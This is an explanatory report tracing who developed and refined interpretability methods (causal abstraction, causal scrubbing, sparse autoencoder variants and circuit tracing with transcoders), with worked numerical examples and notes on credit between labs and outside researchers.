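Patching can show that a head matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and others developed at Stanford, specifies when a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher first writes down the algorithm and decides which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm, a mapping called an alignment. An interchange intervention then sets one variable to the value it would have had for a different input, and replaces the corresponding activations in the network with those from that input.

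If both give the same output for every input and every such swap, the network implements the algorithm under that alignment. In symbols, if $\tau$ translates states of the network $N$ into states of the algorithm $A$, then for every input $x$ and intervention $i$

$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree.

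Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to show why the choice of alignment matters. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

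- For the input (0, 1), the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is false.
- For the input (1, 1), they are (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is true.

Suppose the first neuron stores the first input. Copying its value from the second run into the first should then turn (0, 1) into (1, 1) and change the answer to true. Instead, the neurons become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The algorithm seems wrong, although the network gives the right answer for every input. But if the researcher undoes the rotation before the swap and restores it afterwards, the answer changes to true as predicted. The network stores each input separately, but in directions that each combine both neurons.

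Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. The search found an alignment with 100% accuracy, in which the network first worked out whether the items in each pair matched. It also reached 100% in a language task, but what looked like a stored relation between two words was only the two words stored side by side. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to the language model Alpaca and had the search learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

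Redwood Research took a different approach to the same problem. In causal scrubbing, a researcher draws a diagram of how the model supposedly works, then swaps activations between inputs wherever the diagram implies that this should be harmless. *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a component that supposedly checks whether the first number in a list is above 3. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass, so swapping this component's activation between them should not affect the model's performance. If the diagram leaves out a component, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm makes many such swaps at once, working backwards from the output.

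In an interchange intervention, the researcher often predicts how the output will change. In causal scrubbing, the researcher predicts only that performance will stay the same, so they don't need to find out how the activations encode a value. But scrubbing tests whether everything outside the diagram is irrelevant, which swapping one variable doesn't test. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations can pass.

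Conmy and colleagues credit the Stanford group for the practice of swapping in activations from other inputs, and Redwood for the argument in its favour. DeepMind's Kramár and colleagues draw on Stanford's work more narrowly. They use the swap but write that they are not trying to work out what the components mean, which is the purpose of an alignment. They cite distributed alignment search, but their method does not derive from it.

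### Objections and replies

The result of patching depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers known to implement specific algorithms. ACDC did badly when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. Redwood argues against using zeros in general, because they can put the model in a state that no real input produces, and objects to the random noise in causal tracing for a similar reason. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on which variant to use.

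Nanda replies that this dependence is partly intended. Two prompts that differ only in a name isolate the part of the model that tracks the name, and other pairs can isolate other parts. That is reasonable if the researcher wants to answer a narrow question. But an audit usually has to cover situations nobody chose in advance, so a circuit found with one pair of prompts would be weak evidence in an audit.

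Self-repair is harder to deal with. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a DeepMind paper, illustrates this with a component that passes a value $u$ to the output and a backup that supplies $u$ only if the first component fails. Disabling the first component doesn't change the output, so its measured effect is zero, even though it supplies $u$ in a normal run.

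One remedy is to disable several components together, as causal scrubbing does. Another is to measure only what a component sends directly to the output, but this misses components that act through others. Attribution patching sometimes helps by accident. Nanda notes that it can flag a head with a backup as important because its linear estimate doesn't account for the backup taking over.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zürich and EPFL, raised a more fundamental objection to causal abstraction. It proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment may be arbitrarily complex. A perfect score would then not show that the network implements the algorithm, because the alignment itself could be doing the computation. Distributed alignment search avoids this problem by allowing only rotations,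 but the theory of causal abstraction does not require that restriction.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, though researchers have found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences. This supports the restriction for now, but most researchers look for linear representations, so they could easily have missed non-linear ones.

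Even a linear search can find something the model doesn't use, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one input and 1 for another, but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is 0 for both inputs. Replacing the first input's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the second input's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the swap gave the second coordinate a value it never normally has, which makes the diagonal seem to carry the information. A researcher can guard against this by checking whether patched activations stay within their usual range.

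### Use since 2025

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, applies attribution to sparse autoencoder features to study why a model gives misaligned answers. OpenAI's previous method first selected the features whose activations changed most after a harmful round of training. A feature's activation can change without affecting the answer, so an estimate of the feature's effect is a better guide. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues had suggested using AtP\* on such features. Because gradient attribution is much older than Nanda's post, the resemblance alone would rate no higher than "no documented link".

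Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, also trace causes inside a model, in this case between features. Researchers outside the labs are still improving the older methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), by a group that includes a Carnegie Mellon fellow and an independent researcher, adds a second-order correction to account for the curvature that attribution patching's linear approximation leaves out.

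Ordinary patching now works on fairly large open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used it to find where models store a planned rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the information moved from the last word of the first line to the line break around layer 30. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it stayed at the last word, and patching the line break had almost no effect. A circuit found in one company's model may therefore differ from the one another company's model uses for the same task.

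## Who invented and improved sparse autoencoders?

Activation patching can show that an activation matters to a model's answer, but one activation usually mixes many features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the dictionaries of features described in the first section, are meant to separate them. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1990s. By the end of 2022, Anthropic and a group outside the labs were both using SAEs to address this mixing, called superposition. Since then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, a nonprofit and independent researchers have all fixed defects in SAEs.

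### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE is a small network with two parts. In the version by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

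Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned corrections. The dictionary usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, up to 256 times as many in Anthropic's experiments. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the features, so the network learns to use few of them. The researcher chooses $\lambda$. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

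The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which training pushes the encoder to underestimate feature strengths. In the triangle example from the first section, if only feature A is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). A correct encoder outputs strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0 for the error plus 2 for the penalty. If the encoder outputs 1.5 for A instead, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a lower total of 1.75.

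In general, a lone feature of true strength $s$ comes out as $s - \lambda/2$, or as zero if that is negative. Here $\lambda/2$ is 0.5, so a feature with a strength of 0.4 disappears. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage but lets more features become active, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Who had the idea first?

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as an explanation of how the visual cortex represents images. In 2021, Olshausen was one of four researchers who applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022) listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the features afterwards with dictionary learning, or combine the two.

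Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried the second strategy at Conjecture, an AI safety startup, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial 256-dimensional activations from 512 known directions, with about five present at a time. A simple SAE recovered the directions, which slightly surprised them because it could have reconstructed the activations well without finding the true features. The results on a real language model with 31 million parameters were unclear, but they published anyway so that others could start work.

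Anthropic already had the central idea when Conjecture published its report. Tristan Hume commented under the report that a team at Anthropic had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders, and was trying to extend the method to real data. The team had not looked at some of Conjecture's ways of choosing the dictionary's size, such as counting the features that never activate, so it could still learn from the report's details.

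*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) repeated Conjecture's experiment on artificial data and released the code, because Conjecture's own code was proprietary. It also mentions that Trenton Bricken had done a replication at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out and later became first author of Anthropic's paper.

Researchers outside the frontier labs published the first full paper on SAEs trained on real models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues), in September 2023. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models. They worked at EleutherAI (a nonprofit), MATS (a mentoring programme for new safety researchers), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Sharkey, by then at Apollo, supervised the project. The team used an automatic scoring method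 from OpenAI, and their features scored as easier to explain than single neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods find. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with them raised the smaller model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Cunningham and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly right setting. This is some evidence against there being a single correct dictionary.

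Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October 2023. The team had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because training can favour a neuron with two meanings even when there is no superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron for four features that are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

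So the team turned to dictionary learning. It tried several classic algorithms and chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the network cannot access. Bricken and colleagues call their SAE similar to Conjecture's. They also write that other researchers had independently investigated the approach in interim reports, in response to the toy models paper, and that this work led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

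Robert Huben, a co-author of that paper, set the two methods side by side in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). Huben believed that each team was pleasantly surprised by the other's work, and thought that both had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic. The methods differ in most of the details that two teams would choose for themselves:

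- Cunningham's group studied the residual stream, and Anthropic the MLP layer of a one-layer model.
- Cunningham's group used the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation, while Anthropic learned two separate sets.
- Cunningham's group trained on about 10 million tokens, and Anthropic on 8 billion.
- Anthropic restarted features that had stopped activating, and Cunningham's group did not.

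"Parallel work" is the right grade for the use of SAEs on language models, but that grade depends heavily on Hume's comment, because Anthropic published no SAE results before Conjecture did. The influence is clearer in two cases of credited descent. Conjecture's report responds explicitly to Anthropic's toy models, and Cunningham and colleagues write that they build on Conjecture's report. Sharkey later estimated that Conjecture's report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, a short time, as one would expect if Anthropic was already working on the same thing.

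The two teams soon overlapped. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) extended SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. Hoagy Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

### Four ways to avoid shrinkage

Shrinkage arises because the L1 penalty makes one number do two jobs: it decides whether a feature is active and also how strong it is. In April 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two at Google DeepMind. Their encoder computes a gate $g_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$ for each feature:

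$$f_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not shrink the magnitude. Glen Taggart found a similar method at about the same time, so this was also parallel work. The DeepMind team thanks Taggart for making it more confident in its own results.

OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. In June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero:

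$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The researcher now chooses the number of active features directly and no longer has to search for a good $\lambda$. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI suggested this design, but the idea was about ten years old. Gao and colleagues credit the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published in 2013. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) credits Makhzani and Frey for the design and cites OpenAI only for its performance. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, follows OpenAI's version.

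In July DeepMind responded with a simpler design than its gated one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature a threshold $\theta_i$ that the SAE learns. If $z_i$ is the encoder's value for the feature before any cut-off, then

$$f_i = z_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_i > \theta_i], \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. In the triangle example, reporting feature A at 1.5 incurs the same penalty as reporting it at 2, so training favors the correct value. But a count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent needs a nonzero slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an approximate slope near the threshold, a technique called a straight-through estimator. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, this JumpReLU SAE reconstructed activations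 more accurately than equally sparse gated and TopK SAEs.

Another weakness of TopK is that it uses the same number of features on every token, however simple or complicated. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) set only the average number of features per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, with encoder values of 5, 4 and 3 for the first and 2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which gives the first token three features and the second token one.

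BatchTopK selects the strongest activations across a whole batch, so a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The researchers therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training, which turns the SAE into a version of DeepMind's JumpReLU. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 2B better than TopK at every $k$ they tried, but $k = 16$ was the only setting where it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did.

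### Features the model does not use

An activation can vary a lot in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. An SAE is still trained to reconstruct that variation, so some of its features may describe the training text more than the network's computation. Cunningham and colleagues had already suggested training SAEs to minimize the change in the model's output instead.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this, mainly at Apollo Research. Two of them, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, had written the Conjecture report. They insert the reconstruction into the model, let the later layers run, and compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The new loss replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

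$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(\hat{x})\big) + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $p(x)$ stands for the model's predictions from the original activation. These SAEs explained more of the model's performance than standard SAEs while using fewer features, both in total and on each token, and the features were no harder to interpret. However, every training step has to run the rest of the model.

### Features that absorb one another

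Larger dictionaries can make individual features worse. Suppose an SAE has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily", with perpendicular directions, and the token "Lily" contains both at strength 1. Using both features gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE therefore learns a combined "Lily" feature, and the general feature now detects every female name except Lily. This is called absorption. If a feature for deception similarly failed to detect some cases, an auditor relying on it could miss the one they were looking for.

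Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Their largest had 65,536 features. The first 2,048 had to rebuild the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

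where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term, taken from OpenAI's paper, that keeps features from dying out. If the feature for female names is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "Lily" is not, the general feature has to respond to "Lily" too, because no other feature in that dictionary will.

The test for absorption used features that detect a word's first letter. With 40 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka sparse autoencoders had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed an average of one feature per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known, but they are very different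 from the concepts that matter in a safety audit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a second training run may still produce different features.

Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support, neither of which is a lab, funded the Matryoshka paper. But Neel Nanda, who co-authored both that paper and the BatchTopK paper, was at Google DeepMind, so both are closer to fellowship work than to work done entirely outside the labs.

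### One feature, several layers

The residual stream carries information forward, so separate SAEs on ten layers may each learn the same feature. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to avoid this. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers together and gives each feature one strength $f_i$, but a separate direction in each layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^{l} x^{l} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_d^{l} f + b_d^{l}$$

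The superscript $l$ marks the layer. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Researchers can also apply the same design to two models at once to see what they have in common and where they differ.

### Which designs did other groups adopt?

| Design | Origin | Defect it addresses | Later use by others or in releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Google DeepMind | Shrinkage | OpenAI, as a baseline for comparison |
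| TopK | OpenAI, from a 2013 idea | Shrinkage, and the search for $\lambda$ | *Llama Scope* |
| JumpReLU | Google DeepMind | Shrinkage | Gemma Scope 2; BatchTopK after training |
| End-to-end | Mainly Apollo Research | Features the model ignores | Google DeepMind, for part of Gemma Scope 2 |
| BatchTopK | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Equal number of features on every token | The Matryoshka group; UC Irvine and Georgia Tech |
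| Matryoshka | Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda | Absorption and splitting | Google DeepMind, for Gemma Scope 2 |
| Crosscoder | Anthropic | The same feature in several layers | Google DeepMind, for part of Gemma Scope 2 |

Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's open set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, is the best-documented case of a lab taking up designs from elsewhere. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they trained its SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which puts the most general features first. Training a dictionary over several layers takes a lot of compute, so they started with these general features from finished single-layer SAEs. Many of them represented the same concept in different layers, so the team added a step that skips a feature if an earlier layer already supplied a similar one.

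The grade "credited descent" strictly requires a citation, and the sentence about Matryoshka training has none. It is still the closest grade, because the name is distinctive and Nanda co-wrote both papers. The technique also had a short path to DeepMind, because Nanda was already on the team there.

The end-to-end method is a cleaner example of outside influence, although DeepMind used it less. McDougall and colleagues name Braun and colleagues as the source, along with a 2025 refinement by Adam Karvonen, and nobody from DeepMind was an author of the Apollo paper. They applied the method to a select few dictionaries, in a short final phase of training, with the loss

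$$L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the divergence. For example, if the error is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, $\alpha$ is 200 and the second term is $4\beta$. Training can still reduce the divergence because it treats $\alpha$ as a constant at each step.

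The whole set was still based on DeepMind's own JumpReLU. Because JumpReLU's loss counts active features, the team could add a penalty on features that are active too often, and a strong penalty removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens. By then the team was less excited about fundamental research into new SAE designs and more interested in circuits and in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour.

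### New designs in 2026

Other researchers have continued. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, from UC Irvine and Georgia Tech, deal with repetition between layers more simply than a crosscoder does. They predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one with a linear formula, and train the later SAE only on what the formula gets wrong:

$$r = x^{\text{later}} - (A x^{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

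On Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the new SAEs explained less of the variation in the activations than ordinary SAEs did (78–86% against 82–90%). When SAEs replaced four layers at once and each received clean activations, the new ones preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. When each SAE instead received the output of the previous replacement, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and the new ones did better only with 160 or more.

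Poduval and colleagues use BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced, but credit it to OpenAI's Gao and colleagues, who introduced TopK. Counting citations would therefore credit OpenAI with work done largely outside the labs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which gives each feature its own timescale, also builds on BatchTopK.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) handed the search for better designs to Anthropic's model. Participants in the discussion under the post suspected that many of the gains were noise, and one advised against assuming, without proper tests, that they would carry over to SAEs on real language models.

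The turn-averaged SAE may be the most relevant of the new designs for audits. Three members of Anthropic's fellowship programme describe it in *Circuits Updates* (2026). An ordinary SAE gives a separate list of features for each token, so a 500-token answer with 50 active features per token produces 25,000 feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The fellows average the residual stream over each turn of the conversation and train the SAE on those averages, which reduces the same answer to 50 feature activations.

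They tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, using an exchange where the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest features concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

The fellows then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge both kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. But when it had only the features to identify the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific phrases from the text. An auditor might therefore use the averaged features to find suspicious conversations and the ordinary ones to examine them. Anthropic writes that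 it is generally excited to use the method, but the published test was on Qwen, not Claude.

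## Where did circuit tracing come from, and who maintains it now?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which features are in an activation, but not how the network got from one set of features to the next. Circuit tracing is meant to show those steps. People at Anthropic helped to start the method, university researchers first tested it, Anthropic extended it to Claude, and an organisation outside the labs now maintains the public code.

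### Why autoencoders do not give circuits

Suppose one SAE lists the features before an MLP layer and another lists those after it. Between them are thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function. One neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the strengths of two earlier features. If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and a small change in a has no effect. If both are 1, it outputs 0.5, and a small change in a changes the output by the same amount. The connection between feature and neuron therefore has no fixed strength. Attribution patching has the same problem, because the slope it uses holds only for one prompt.

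Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe a limit of patching on one prompt in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. It may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes has no effect.

Their solution is the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that imitates the whole MLP layer. If $x$ is the layer's input, the transcoder computes

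$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

This is almost the SAE from the previous section, but the target is now the layer's output instead of its input. The nonlinearity sits inside each feature, so everything between two features in different layers is linear. If $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes to the residual stream, and $e_j$ is the direction that a later feature $j$ reads from it, then at the same token $i$ contributes

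$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of $j$. The product in brackets depends only on the trained weights. If it is 0.5, a strength of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's input, whatever the prompt. (Attention heads also carry features between tokens, which needs a longer formula.)

Researchers can also use the weights to work out what a feature responds to without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would activate it most. The top ones were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

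They also checked whether transcoder features are harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind test on a model with 410 million parameters, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. The difference is too small to favour either, but transcoders made circuits easier to trace without making features obviously harder to understand.

### Where the idea came from

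Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia. Neel Nanda was at Google DeepMind by then, so the paper is closer to fellowship work than to purely outside work. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda credit two earlier groups, one led by Adly Templeton of Anthropic, with proposing transcoders without exploring them. In the acknowledgements, they thank Joshua Batson, also of Anthropic, for the discussion that inspired the project.

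EleutherAI then developed the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d z + W_s x + b_d$$

The sparsity penalty does not apply to $W_s$, so the transcoder needs no features for the linear part of the layer's computation, and it imitates the layer more accurately as a result. Anthropic's next design took a different approach that does not depend on $W_s$.

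That design, the cross-layer transcoder, appeared in March 2025 in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, the reconstruction at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_d^{k \to l} a^{k}$$

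The reason is that similar features often recur across a model's layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the diagram much easier to read, but it can hide real interactions. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

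Cross-layer transcoders are also expensive to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. A university group could afford the first, but many would struggle to afford the second.

### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, as a person would, or it might just have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

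The researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in this case one with 30 million features. The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half the prompts.

Next, the researchers make the copy's output match the original model's exactly for this one prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add these differences back as constants, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The input to every feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

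Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. For a source $s$ with strength $a_s$ and a target $t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive:

- 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "Texas"
- 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from "say a capital"
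- 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 directly from "Dallas"

Its total input is 2, of which Texas supplies 60%, "say a capital" 30% and Dallas 10%.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They need to count indirect influence, because a node can matter a lot without touching the output. If Texas gets 70% of its own input from Dallas, the influence of Dallas on "Austin" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52, far more than its direct edge suggests. To do this for all nodes at once, they put the shares (ignoring minus signs) into a matrix $A$ and add up paths of every length:

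$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, they keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group similar features by hand, such as those related to Texas.

The Dallas graph contained both mechanisms. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin. Another went straight from Dallas to Austin.

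But the graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the weights, so only the indirect effects and the final answer can differ from what the graph predicts. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and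 the effect of removing it from the model. That is high enough for the graph to suggest hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What Anthropic took and what it added

The grade here is credited descent, and the credit is unusually specific. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They name a paper by Ge and colleagues as the other most closely related work. They say they added features that span layers, pruning that considers the whole graph, error nodes and a better visual interface. Their features use JumpReLU, an older activation function that Google DeepMind had applied to SAEs in 2024. They thank Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led that work, for advice on implementing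 it.

Anthropic would probably have developed circuit tracing without the outside paper. In its 2021 paper on transformer circuits, it had already frozen attention patterns to make the rest of a model linear, and had discussed treating MLP layers similarly. Templeton and Batson also had the idea of transcoders early on. Nine months before Anthropic's circuit tracing paper, Dunefsky and colleagues provided evidence that transcoders worked and a procedure for finding circuits with them. I guess that Anthropic would have taken months longer without their work, not years, but no document settles this.

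### The public release

Anthropic published its circuit tracing method in March 2025 and working code on 29 May. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code, circuit-tracer, to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, who were mentored by Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, an outside organisation, built the front end into Neuronpedia, its website for exploring features, where anyone can type a prompt and get a graph without installing anything. The first graphs for Gemma 2 2B used transcoders from Gemma Scope, which was made by DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic.

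The graph viewer Anthropic shared is a simplified version of the one its staff use, and the company has not made the dictionaries for Claude public.

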